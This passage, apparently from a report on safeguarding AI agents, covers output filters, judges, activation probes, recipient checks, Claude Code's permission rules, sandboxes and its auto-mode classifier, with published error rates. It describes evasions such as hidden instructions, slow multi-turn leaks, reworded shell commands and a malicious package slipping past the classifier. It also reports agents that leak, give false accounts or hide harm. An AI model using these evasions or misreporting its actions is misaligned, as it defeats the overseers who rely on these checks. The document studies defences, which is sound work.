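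Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on prompts. A prompt can hide an instruction that the model has time to unpack but a faster filter doesn't. The version published in 2026, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, points out that filters are usually much smaller than the models they protect, because a large filter would be slow and expensive. The result could matter for prompt injection, where the hidden instruction would be in a document that the agent reads.

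The result for outputs is further from practice. Ball and colleagues designed both the second model and the measure of harm for the proof, and the harm exists only for something that can solve the puzzle. They describe this as nature judging the output in the long run. A software vendor who receives an email about seats won't extract random numbers from it, so this harm wouldn't arise. Ball and colleagues concede that their models may behave in contrived ways, and that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a harder case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the firm drop certain kinds of client.

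One argument for taking contrived examples seriously comes from Ethereum, a system for programs that handle digital money. In 2016 an attacker stole more than $60 million there by using a flaw that had once looked artificial. This is a fair reason not to rely on an outside filter to contain a model that may be working against its user, but it doesn't show that the outputs of ordinary agents are hard to judge.

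### Average errors and errors under attack

None of these theorems gives an error rate for ordinary use. A filter can misjudge infinitely many texts and still rarely be wrong if the agent rarely writes those texts.

Amer and colleagues prove that every rule, even an undecidable one, has a filter that misses no violations and rarely blocks permitted outputs. Take a finite set of texts that makes up more than 99% of what the agent normally writes. A filter that passes only the permitted texts in that set has no misses, and the chance that it blocks a permitted output is below 1%. Someone has to sort the set into permitted and forbidden texts first, and for an undecidable rule no single algorithm can do this for every possible set. The set would be too large to sort for free-form email, but such a filter is already practical for an agent that sends only standard delivery notices.

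A low average error rate is no protection against an attacker, who looks for the texts that the filter gets wrong. Suppose that an attacker controls one Norbridge email in 1,000, that half of those get a secret past the filter, and that each leak costs the firm $200,000. The expected loss is at least

1/1,000 × 1/2 × $200,000 = $100 per email,

even if the filter makes no mistakes on the other 999. Measuring the filter on ordinary email would never reveal this loss. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that a rule about meaning or effects specify which error rate it tolerates, in what kind of use and against what kind of attacker. "The agent must never reveal the deal" is a promise that nobody can check. "At most one leak in 100 attempts by a tester who knows how the filter works" is one that Norbridge could test.

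### Watching actions instead of reading text

No filter can always determine from a program's text whether the program will ever delete a file. But software that checks each action just before it happens, and stops the program if the action is on a list, can prevent every deletion. Amer and colleagues call such software a "monitor" and prove that it can enforce a ban on named actions exactly, meaning it stops every forbidden action and never stops a program that has followed the rule.

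The monitor avoids the halting problem because it doesn't have to predict anything. If a program runs forever without trying to delete a file, the monitor never steps in. By contrast, a check on a program's text before it runs can enforce a rule exactly only if the rule is decidable, as Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider proved in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006).

A monitor's rule can also depend on earlier actions. Norbridge could forbid the agent from sending any outside email after it has opened the deal files. Software could enforce that rule exactly, and it would stop both drafts to the software vendor regardless of their wording. It would also stop the email about desks if the agent had opened the files that morning. The monitor would be applying the rule correctly, but the manager would not get the desks.

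Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor that can only stop a program can enforce only rules against something happening. It can't, for example, make an agent answer every customer. The monitor also has to see every action in time to stop it, which an operator's program can't do for web searches that run on the model company's own servers. Someone also has to specify the harmful actions in advance. A program that only writes an ordinary file can still cause damage if someone later runs that file without a monitor in place.

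The most important limit for Norbridge is that an email is harmful only if it contains the wrong information. A monitor can exactly enforce "no email to outside addresses", but to enforce "no outside email that reveals the deal", it has to judge the text before the email goes out. Amer and colleagues prove that this judgment is no easier for a monitor than for a filter.

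## Filters that judge meaning, recipient or action

A phrase filter compares only characters, so it passes an email that reveals a secret in words not on its list, such as "because Norbridge is buying Calder". Other filters compare the email's meaning with the secret, check whether the recipient may know it, or restrict what the agent can do regardless of the text. These need information that a phrase list doesn't contain, such as a description of the secret, a record of who may know it, or a list of permitted actions and destinations.

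### Scoring meaning against a threshold

Fuzzy matching is the smallest step away from exact matching. It counts how many characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn part of the text into a listed phrase, and reports a match if the number is small. "Aquire Calder" is one edit away from "acquire Calder", so a filter that allows two edits catches the typo. But "require Calder" is only two edits away, so the same filter would stop "We require Calder pumps for the new plant". "Buying Calder" is six edits away, and any filter loose enough to catch it would also stop the sentence about pumps.

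A semantic filter uses a model to score an output's meaning. A common method uses a model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The filter then compares the output's list with the list for a description of the secret. The usual measure, cosine similarity, multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results and divides by the product of the lists' lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) score (12 + 12)/(5 × 5), or 0.96, while identical lists score 1.

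Suppose Norbridge describes its secret as "Norbridge will acquire Calder on 3 March". The table gives invented but plausible scores for six sentences the agent might send to an outside company.

| Sentence | Leak? | Similarity to the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Norbridge is buying Calder on 3 March | yes | 0.95 |
| Norbridge will collect pumps from Calder on 3 March | no | 0.86 |
| We're taking over a pump maker in Leeds | yes | 0.78 |
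| Norbridge will open an office in Leeds in March | no | 0.70 |
| From 3 March we'll have sixty more staff, all in Leeds | yes | 0.58 |
| Please deliver twelve desks on Thursday morning | no | 0.12 |

The filter blocks any sentence that scores at or above a threshold. At 0.90, it catches one of the three leaks and blocks no harmless sentences. At 0.75, it catches two leaks but also blocks the sentence about collecting pumps. Catching all three requires a threshold of 0.58 or lower, which also blocks the sentence about the Leeds office. No threshold separates the leaks from the harmless sentences, because the sentence about pumps shares both company names and the date with the secret, while the hint about staff shares only the date.

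Researchers often compare detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen leak scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. The table's three leaks and three harmless sentences form nine pairs. The sentence about buying Calder outscores all three harmless ones, the one about a pump maker outscores two, and the one about staff outscores one. The leak therefore scores higher in six of the nine pairs, an AUROC of 0.67. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector would give 1.

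Norbridge should also score each sentence separately, because one sentence about Calder barely changes the embedding of a long email about software seats. But each sentence scored adds another chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly stops 1% of harmless sentences, and its errors are independent, it stops nearly 10% of harmless ten-sentence emails (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

### Classifiers and judges

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead of comparing a text with one description. Llama Guard, for example, is a language model that Meta trained to label messages as safe or unsafe. Its categories cover general kinds of harm, so it has no information about Calder. Norbridge could train its own classifier, but it would first have to write and label many emails about a deal that only a few people are allowed to know about.

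A judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the text with written instructions, such as "Could the reader of this email work out that Norbridge is buying Calder?" It needs no training examples, and it may catch the hint about staff in Leeds, even though the hint shares little wording with the secret. However, the instructions contain the secret, so Norbridge has to protect them as carefully as the deal files.

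A judge that returns a score also needs a threshold. Ogundoyin and Ikram tested Mistral-Small-24B as a judge on the 299 unclear cases that people had labelled, 32 of which were leaks. It gave each text a score from 0 to 1 for whether it disclosed the protected fact.

| Threshold | Leaks missed (of 32) | False alarms (of 267) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.72 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 12 | 1 |

Other researchers set the 0.72 threshold in *AgentLeak* for their own judge and texts. On the 299 new cases, it missed three times as many leaks as 0.50 and produced no fewer false alarms. Norbridge would therefore need labelled examples from its own email to set a threshold. Ogundoyin and Ikram chose 0.50 using those same 299 cases, so its error rates on other cases are probably somewhat higher.

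### Five detectors on the same attacks

In June 2026, Chauhan and Revankar compared five ways of detecting attempts to extract passwords and keys from a language model. They ran attack prompts from public collections on Qwen 2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and measured false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts about similar tasks. Four detectors examined the text the model wrote, while the fifth, a probe, examined the model's internal activity before it wrote anything.

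| Detector | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Substring matching | 0.73 | 8% |
| Fuzzy matching | 0.80 | 11% |
| Embedding similarity | 0.90 | 9% |
| Llama Guard | 0.85 | 18% |
| Probe of internal activity | 0.998 | 1.5% |

Embeddings caught much more than exact matching at almost the same false-alarm rate. Llama Guard caught less than embeddings and had a higher false-alarm rate, perhaps because its general categories of harm don't fit leaked passwords well.

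The probe uses the numbers that a language model computes, layer by layer, before it chooses its next word. Chauhan and Revankar recorded the typical values of these numbers on harmless prompts. For each new prompt, the probe measures how far the values in the last quarter of the layers are from those typical values, and a small neural network classifies the prompt from these distances. The probe runs before the model produces any output, so disguising the output doesn't affect it. In a separate test with disguised outputs, the probe remained accurate while the text detectors got worse.

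An AUROC of 0.998 is unlikely to carry over to a workplace. Chauhan and Revankar knew where the passwords were in each prompt and used that to choose where to measure. They warn against treating the result as a guarantee. A probe also needs access to the model's internals, which vendors of closed models don't normally give their customers. The test also didn't cover passwords in the arguments of tool calls. Chauhan and Revankar call this a severe blind spot because agents use passwords mainly there.

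The attacks in this test also differ from Norbridge's main problem. Each attack prompt asked for a password, so the probe could respond to the request. In the email to the software vendor, the agent added the secret without being asked, to support a reasonable argument. To catch that kind of mistake, a probe would have to recognise that the model was about to use a fact in the wrong place, which Chauhan and Revankar didn't test.

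Another test covered slow leaks, in which each message gives away too little to trigger a detector. It used 50 conversations of 20 turns, and four to eight of the turns in each were attempts to extract a small part of a secret. Llama Guard, checking one turn at a time, caught 12% of these conversations, and substring matching caught none. A detector that estimated the leaked information in each turn and kept a running total caught 90% without wrongly blocking any.

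The running total had a limit of 10 bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The estimate for a single turn can't exceed about 4.1 bits, so the detector needs at least three turns to reach the limit. The conversations it missed leaked early and ended before the total reached the limit. An attacker could also reset the total by starting a new conversation. Norbridge could prevent this by keeping a total for each recipient.

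### Judging the recipient

A filter that scores only meaning gives "Norbridge is buying Calder on 3 March" the same score whether the message goes to Norbridge's outside lawyers, who need to read it, or to the software vendor, who must not see it.

RECONS, which Ogundoyin and Ikram described in October 2026, detects protected facts in a message, decides whether the recipient may have each one, and replaces, rewrites or removes only those the recipient may not have. At Norbridge, the lawyers would receive the sentence about Calder unchanged, while the vendor would receive an email without it.

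The recipient matters more as agents pass work to other agents. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran the same 485 scenarios with teams of different sizes and structures. Whatever the team, between 60.6% and 62.8% of scenarios had a leak. But the share in which a protected fact reached an agent outside the original pair rose to as much as 52.2%, in a hierarchy of seven agents.

RECONS cut unauthorised disclosure from 96.7% to 29.25%. Presidio cut it to 35.5%, and blanket redaction, which removes every protected fact it detects, cut it to 28.3%. But RECONS kept 94.1% of the disclosures that recipients were allowed to receive, while blanket redaction kept only 20.5%. At Norbridge, blanket redaction would usually leave the lawyers with an email that omitted the deal they were supposed to work on.

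Judging the recipient therefore removed most false alarms but did little to reduce misses. Detection failures caused 95.5% of the remaining disclosures, and in almost all the others RECONS couldn't identify the recipient. The detector's recall, the share of protected facts it found, varied by type of fact.

| Type of fact | Examples | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Recognisable by format | account numbers, dates of birth | 85.0% |
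| Sensitive because of the value | names, addresses, amounts | 65.1% |
| Sensitive because of the meaning | diagnoses, legal strategies | 36.0% |

The Calder deal belongs in the last row. If the same recall applied at Norbridge, nearly two-thirds of leaks would not reach the step that checks the recipient. Agents may also be most likely to leak facts of this type. In runs with Gemini 3.7 Flash, agents forwarded identifiers such as account numbers to newly added agents in at most 3.7% of cases, but forwarded confidential strategies in 27.6% and internal notes in 36.4%.

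RECONS also relies on someone else to decide who may know what. In the tests, each scenario came with its own access rules, and anything not listed in them was forbidden. Norbridge would have to list the people who may know about Calder and update the list whenever it brought in another adviser. Firms often keep such a list for a secret deal. An email has an address to look up in the list, though several people may read that mailbox. A log entry or a stored file has no single recipient.

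### Rules on tool calls

A gate can also check the action instead of the message. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes three kinds of rule for tool calls in Claude Code. An allow rule lets a matching call run without asking the user, an ask rule always asks, and a deny rule blocks the call. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. If an operator denies every command that starts with `aws`, an allow rule for one harmless `aws` command has no effect.

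Claude Code enforces these rules, so neither the model nor an injected instruction it follows can change them. A rule that names a whole tool is also exact. Claude Code removes a denied tool from the list it gives the model, and any attempt to call it fails. If Norbridge denied its agent the email tool, the agent couldn't send an email through that tool, whatever the wording.

Rules for shell commands are less reliable because the whole instruction is in a single string, and many different strings can have the same effect, as with "acquire Calder" and "buying Calder". Claude Code normalises commands before matching, for instance by splitting a chain of commands into its parts and ignoring certain programs that only start another program. But Anthropic warns that a deny or ask rule covers the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

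A typical rule of this kind would let a download program fetch pages from only one website by matching the start of the command, up to and including the site's address. But an agent may fetch the same page with a command that has its options in a different order or the address stored in a variable. If an allow rule fails to match that command, the user gets an unnecessary permission request, and if a deny rule fails to match it, the forbidden command can run. Allow rules can also be too broad, since one that covers a program that runs other programs permits whatever those programs do, including deleting files.

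Rules about files have a similar gap. A rule against reading a file applies to Claude Code's own file tools and to common commands that name the file, but it doesn't stop a script from opening the file in its own code.

### Sandboxes and permitted destinations

A sandbox restricts a program while it runs, whatever command started it. In Claude Code's version, the operating system limits which files a shell command can change and which internet sites it can reach. The same limits apply to every program the command starts. Anthropic points out that the limits hold even when an approved command does more than its name suggests, which a rule on the command's text can't guarantee.

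A sandboxed command can reach the internet only through a proxy, a separate program that checks the name of the requested site against a list of permitted destinations. The list starts empty, and someone has to approve each new site or add it in advance. If the agent followed an injected instruction to upload the deal file to an attacker's site, the proxy would normally block the connection, even if no filter could recognise the file's text.

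The proxy checks where data is going, but by default it doesn't inspect the data itself, because the connection is encrypted. If the proxy allows a site where anyone can publish, such as github.com, a program can send secrets there. The proxy also relies on the site name that the program gives it, and hostile code may be able to exploit this to reach a site that isn't on the list.

A sandbox can also keep a password from the agent. With an optional setting, Claude Code gives the sandboxed command a placeholder, and the proxy swaps in the real password only on requests to permitted sites. The command can still log in, but if the agent copies the placeholder into an email, the recipient gets nothing useful. Norbridge can't protect the Calder deal this way, because the agent has to read about the deal to draft documents on it.

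These protections cover less than a user might expect. The sandbox is off by default and applies only to shell commands, so Claude Code's own file and web tools run outside it. By default, a sandboxed command can read almost any file on the computer, including files with passwords. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the operator has changed a setting. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* (2026) tells staff that the most common mistake is assuming the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. To protect one file fully, an operator needs both a deny rule for the file tools and a sandbox rule for shell commands.

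Norbridge could apply the same idea to email with a list of permitted addresses. This would stop an injected email to a stranger. But the software vendor is an ordinary business contact and would be on the list, so both drafts about Calder would pass.

### How the auto mode classifier decides

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier that evaluates the action, its destination and, to some extent, the content. The classifier is a language model separate from the agent and usually runs on Claude Sonnet 5. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code first applies the operator's allow, ask and deny rules, then approves most read-only actions and edits inside the project folder. The classifier checks nearly everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

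Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, such as one that permits every shell command, because dangerous commands would otherwise skip the classifier. Narrow allow rules stay active, so a command that matches one skips the classifier even if it includes a destructive option. Operators can send every shell command to the classifier instead, but this adds delay.

The classifier receives the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue that a risky action is safe. It also withholds the results of tool calls, because injected instructions usually arrive in them. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on overeager actions when it also received the explanations and results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things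 the user had plainly asked for.

The classifier decides in one or two stages. It first answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it blocks, it reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and the second answer is final.

The classifier follows rules written in ordinary language. According to Anthropic, hard denials always apply, even when the user explicitly requests the action. They cover sending private data to an untrusted destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Soft denials cover destructive actions that the user may have intended. An exception or a request that describes the exact action can override them. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a project, but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

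The classifier judges data transfers largely by their destination. By default, it treats only the project's folder and the code repositories already linked to it as trusted. The operator can add other sites and services by describing them in plain language. Anthropic says the classifier also checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the agent uploads code, since an upload that is routine in one place can be a leak in another. A private destination is acceptable for confidential work but not for passwords or personal data.

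One default rule that comes close to what Norbridge needs blocks sensitive details, such as code names, in messages to other people unless the user authorised those details for that recipient. The manager asked for a discount and never authorised telling the vendor about Calder, so the rule should cover both drafts. But the classifier doesn't receive tool results, including the deal file. It would have to identify the acquisition as secret from the email alone, unless Norbridge had said so in the standing instructions.

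### The classifier's error rates

When it introduced auto mode in 2026, Anthropic published error rates for each stage.

| Test | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 invented data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage releases most of the harmless calls that the first stage blocked, but also some dangerous ones. On ordinary work, it cuts wrongly blocked calls from about 850 in 10,000 to about 40. On the invented leaks, it raises misses from 18 to 57. A firm that cared more about leaks than interruptions might prefer the first stage alone.

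The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, it treated a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tested changes to the classifier's instructions to fix this, but in every version the drawbacks outweighed the benefits.

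Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project and its destinations. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%.

That fall includes attacks that Anthropic had seen while making the changes. Apollo also tested the classifier on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. The new version caught about half of the withheld attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version had missed 12% of these attacks, the new one would miss nearly 8% (half of the 12%, plus 2% of the other 88%). So most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. Apollo designed its attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses,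 so these rates don't describe ordinary work.

None of the 720 prompt-injection attempts in Trajectory Labs' tests succeeded in auto mode, but this is weak evidence of the classifier's effectiveness because it had few successful attacks to stop. With no permission checks at all, attacks on the same Claude models succeeded on average only 0.09% of the time. The effect of a gate is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where OpenAI's automatic reviewer reduced the attack success rate by about two thirds, from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. Trajectory Labs had also tuned its attacks on an older Claude model, so an attacker who could practise against the current models and the classifier might do better.

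The programmer Simon Willison accepted in August 2026 that auto mode is better than constant permission requests but wanted more independent confirmation. He gave the example of a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to download and run a second package before testing the code. The command looks like ordinary preparation, and the classifier never receives the harmful code. Willison would rather restrict what an agent can reach. A sandbox with a short list of allowed destinations does this, and would limit what such a package could send out even if the classifier approved the command.

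### Delay, money and opacity

Delay is rarely a reason to prefer a phrase filter for email. In Chauhan and Revankar's prototype, a text search for canaries added 2 milliseconds, the probe added 1, and a filter that cleaned the output added 50. A judge takes longer because another language model has to process the text. But Norbridge's agent drafts only about 1,000 outside emails in three months, so a judge that took two seconds per email would add about half an hour over that period. Delay matters more for a coding agent, which may run hundreds of commands in an afternoon and has to wait for a check before each one. This is why Claude Code lets harmless reads and edits skip the classifier.

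Every call to a judge or classifier uses computing time, and the classifier in auto mode processes part of the conversation as well as the pending action. Anthropic stopped charging individual and small-team subscribers for these checks in August 2026, but still counts them towards usage for large companies and for developers who pay by the amount of text. Rules and sandboxes cost almost nothing to run, but staff have to be paid to write lists of permitted tools, people and destinations, and to correct them when they block legitimate work.

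A phrase filter can report which entry matched, but an embedding filter can report only a score, such as 0.78, and the scores of the nearest examples. A judge can write an explanation, but it may not give the real reason for the verdict. In most Claude Code sessions, the agent receives only the fixed message "Blocked by classifier". This gives little help to an agent trying to evade the check, but a well-meaning agent also has to guess what was wrong.

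A classifier's errors are also harder to predict than a phrase filter's. Norbridge can work out whether its phrase filter will stop a given sentence, but it can only test a classifier on examples and hope that new emails are similar. If a user tells Claude Code "don't contact the vendor", the classifier will treat this as a reason to block. However, that instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen. Anthropic can also switch the classifier to a different model remotely. The error rates it published at launch came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the default is now Sonnet 5, so an operator who relies on such rates needs to repeat the tests after each change.

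## How a permission request is put to the user

Norbridge's filter doesn't block the words "because Norbridge is buying Calder on 3 March", so the manager's approval is the last check before the software vendor reads them. The manager can judge only what the program shows her, and her answer protects the firm only if the program then does exactly what she approved.

### A procedure with a human step

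A protocol is a fixed sequence of messages that computers exchange. In 2007 the security engineer Carl Ellison used the word "ceremony" for a protocol together with the people who take part in it. According to his abstract, quoted on the security blog Shostack + Friends (2007), a secure ceremony must withstand attempts to deceive those people as well as technical attacks. Ellison also wrote that some secure protocols lead to ceremonies that nobody can make secure.

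In *Ceremony Analysis*, Radke, Boyd and colleagues retell his example of an encrypted connection to a website. An attacker sends someone a link with the right site name but the wrong address, and the browser displays only the name. When the person clicks, the browser sets up an encrypted connection to the attacker's machine, which opens a second connection to the real site and relays everything, including the password. The encryption works on both connections, but the ceremony fails because the person never saw the address, which was the one fact they needed.

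Norbridge's approval step could fail in the same way. Suppose the program shows the manager only the recipient and subject line, then sends the email correctly after she clicks to approve it. The vendor would still learn about Calder, even though all the software worked, because she approved the email without seeing its text.

Karlof, Tygar and Wagner (2009), in *Conditioned-safe Ceremonies and a User Study of an Application to Web Authentication*, proposed designing ceremonies so that people's habitual responses are safe. Radke and colleagues summarise the approach as using several layers of defence and "forcing functions", which stop a user from continuing until they complete a critical step. For example, a microwave oven won't run until its door is closed. Norbridge's program could keep the "Send" button inactive until the manager has opened the full text of the email, but she could still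 open it without reading it.

Radke and colleagues also warn that people will go through a security decision if that is the only way to reach their goal. The manager wants a discount, so she will probably approve the email if that is the only way to get one. A safer design would give her another way to get it, such as a button that removes the sentence about Calder and sends the rest.

### When the program asks

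Products differ in what triggers a request. Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 products and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent runs, 16 let users set boundaries, such as permitted folders, and 14 let users write rules. Many combine these methods, so a request appears only when an action falls outside the boundaries or rules. Products also differ in their initial restrictions. Wang and colleagues contrast Aider, a coding agent with no sandbox, with OpenAI's Codex, which works in a container cut off from the network.

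Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes in detail when CoCo, the data company's own agent, asks for permission. By default, CoCo edits most files without asking, but it needs approval to change files that hold passwords or control how a project is built. An operator can require separate approvals for contacting a website and for using its response. Running code inside a live web page always triggers a request, even if the user has turned approvals off, because one harmless use could otherwise let a malicious page steal data later.

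Other requests appear because the software can't determine whether an action is safe. CoCo prompts the user if its automatic classifier fails or takes too long. Claude Code prompts the user when it can't fully parse a command, and always does so for commands longer than 10,000 characters. This is safer than running them unchecked, but these are the commands a person is least able to judge.

Norbridge's trigger, an address outside the firm, is easy to check and doesn't depend on the wording. It also applies to both the email about desks and the email about Calder, so the text of the request has to show how they differ.

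### Commands and their effects

A request can show the raw action, its effect or both. In an example from Anthropic, Claude Code displays the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test` and a list of possible answers. Most programmers would understand that command, but other commands are much harder to read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex asked for approval of a script that checked for the file, made the replacement and searched for both words afterwards. The request could have shown the one-word change instead. A short command can be just as hard to understand, since approving a project's setup script authorises whatever the script contains.

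Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about agents misusing access to files. Most came from GitHub, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. In 158 of the reports, an agent had done confirmed harm, such as deleting or leaking files. Another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm.

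The user's review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the problem was automatic approval, typically because the user had turned permission requests off. In 31, a request appeared but didn't give the user enough information to decide. Some reports belong to both groups.

These counts are not failure rates, because people report a deleted folder but hardly ever report a request that they read and sensibly refused. The labels also required judgement. The researchers analysed 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its work. Clearer wording could have helped directly in the 31 reports, but not where the user saw no request. Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent, uninformative requests drive people to approve everything automatically. If so, clearer requests might also have prevented some of the other 80.

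YoloFS is a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. At the end of a session, the user sees a list of the files that the agent changed, deleted or renamed, whatever commands it used. YoloFS asks for permission in advance only for sensitive access, such as a program trying to read a private key. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent took the changes to be part of the task, but they were still held for the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as without YoloFS, with fewer interruptions.

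This works because a file system can keep the old version. Norbridge has to ask before emailing a vendor about Calder, because the disclosure can't be undone once the vendor has read the email. A request should tell the user whether the action can be undone. If it can, the user may reasonably approve it quickly or review it later along with others.

### A true but vague summary

"Email the vendor to negotiate a lower renewal price" accurately summarizes both the email that reveals the Calder deal and one that leaves Calder out. The manager would approve only one of these emails, so her "yes" to the summary doesn't show which one she accepts. Approving a summary amounts to approving the action only if the user would accept every action that fits the summary.

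Checking the agent's summary for false statements wouldn't reveal the leak, because the summary is true. The agent may have left out the acquisition innocently, since it mentioned it only as a supporting detail and summaries normally omit those. The same misjudgement would then cause the leak and keep the manager from noticing it. An agent that follows an injected instruction, or pursues a goal of its own, could write a vague summary on purpose.

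Agents' accounts can be false as well as vague. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell from a report how the agent reacted to the harm, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%. One agent erased a file and right afterward reported that no problems had occurred.

The program should therefore show the user the recipient, text and attachments directly from the tool call, because these determine what the vendor will receive. It can add the agent's summary underneath, labelled as the agent's own, but the user shouldn't have to rely on it.

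### Two requests for the same email

The table shows two ways to ask the manager about the email containing the sentence "We will need sixty more seats, because Norbridge is buying Calder on 3 March."

| Part of the request | Poor version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | "The software vendor" | "An account manager at the software vendor, outside Norbridge" |
| Content | "Negotiates the price of the software renewal" | the full email, with the sentence about Calder highlighted |
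| Reason for concern | none | "You asked for a discount. This email also mentions an acquisition, and the agent has opened a confidential file." |
| Can it be undone? | no information | "You can't take this email back once it has gone out." |
| Options | "Yes" or "Yes, and always allow email" | "Send without this sentence", "Send as written" or "Don't send" |

Ordinary software can produce most of the better version. It can look up whether the address belongs to Norbridge, copy the text from the tool call and check a log of the files the agent has opened. Highlighting the right sentence is harder, because it requires a filter that judges meaning. If that filter misses the sentence, the manager can still find it in the full text, though a highlight elsewhere might draw her attention away from it.

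The better version is suitable only if the manager is allowed to know about the deal. If she isn't, the highlighted sentence about Calder reveals the deal to her. The program should instead block the email without showing it to her, or send the request to someone who already knows about the deal.

### Once, this session or always

CoCo offers four answers to a typical request: allow the action once, allow the tool for the rest of the session, always allow it on this computer, or reject the action. In Claude Code, a permanent approval for a command applies to future sessions in the same project, but an approval for editing files ends with the session. Claude Code offers a lasting approval only when the request can show everything the approval would cover. Otherwise, the user can approve the action once or write a rule separately.

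Wang and colleagues found that "always allow" clicks steadily widen an agent's permissions, and that only two of the 21 products provided any way to narrow them again. Claude Code now lets users remove individual rules and CoCo can clear all its saved approvals, though users have to remember to do so. The count therefore seems to be based on a strict definition, or products have changed since April 2026.

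A lasting approval can also be too broad from the start. If the manager permanently approves the email tool because of the desks, the program won't ask her about Calder. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a program that offers narrower choices. Before an agent emails a report, for example, the user can choose which files the approval covers and who may receive them.

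ConLeash describes each tool call by four properties: where the information comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as reading or deleting. Li and colleagues write this as φ = ⟨source, destination, sensitivity, effects⟩. An earlier approval φ′ covers a new call φ only if every property of φ falls within the corresponding property of φ′. Suppose a user has allowed the agent to read non-sensitive files in a sales folder. That approval covers reading another non-sensitive file in the folder, but not deleting it (a different effect) or searching the user's whole home directory (a broader source). If an approval doesn't cover the call, ConLeash prompts the user again.

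Fixed rules make the comparison, but a language model first classifies each call, and it can make mistakes. Li and colleagues tested this combination, ConLeash, on 984 mostly artificial sequences of tool calls. It let through 98.3% of the calls that earlier approvals covered and caught 99.4% of those that went further. In records of 50 real sessions from six developers, it caught 278 of 291 calls that exceeded earlier approvals. A permanent approval for a whole tool or server caught none of them, because it stops all further requests. Claude Code's auto mode caught six, but it is designed to detect dangerous actions, not actions that exceed an earlier approval. Li and colleagues also labeled the 291 calls using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary.

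They then tested ConLeash with 16 people, nine of whom used agents daily. Each person did three tasks with ConLeash's requests and three with the usual choice of "Allow", "Deny" or "Always Allow". The order of the tasks and the two designs varied between people. In four of the six tasks, the agent tried to go beyond an earlier approval. In three further tasks, participants used ConLeash to write a standing rule, such as never sending a tax form to others, and then worked with a real agent.

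| Result | ConLeash | Usual choices |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in which people chose "Always Allow" | 46.3% | 13.3% |
| Median confidence in the scope of their permissions (out of 5) | 5 | 3 |
| People who preferred this design | 15 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

ConLeash didn't need to ask the user about 41.9% of the tool calls because earlier approvals covered them. It also enforced 45 of the 48 standing rules. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it to interpret.

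More lasting approvals are an improvement only if their scopes are right. ConLeash at least limited the scopes, while the usual "Always Allow" covered the whole tool. But the results concern people's choices and opinions, so they don't establish that participants noticed more harmful actions. The study had 16 volunteers, recruited from university mailing lists and LinkedIn, so its results justify little more than trying scoped choices.

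At Norbridge, an approval for emailing the vendor files from the software folder wouldn't cover an attachment from the deal folder. But the leak is in the text of the email, so an approval based only on attachments and recipients would still cover that email. If Norbridge marked the deal folder as sensitive, ConLeash could use its sensitivity label to stop applying an approval for non-sensitive emails once the agent had opened a file in that folder. The program would then also ask the manager about the email about desks, whereas a monitor that bans outside email after such a file is opened would block it.

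### Silence and refusal

An agent that needs a manager's approval to send an email should wait if the manager is at lunch. Snowflake warns that an overnight task in CoCo will stall if it needs an approval, but considers this safer than approving the action automatically. Snowflake suggests running a new automation once during the day and approving the tools it needs. An operator could also set a time limit after which the program treats silence as a refusal, because treating it as consent would give the agent permission whenever nobody was watching.

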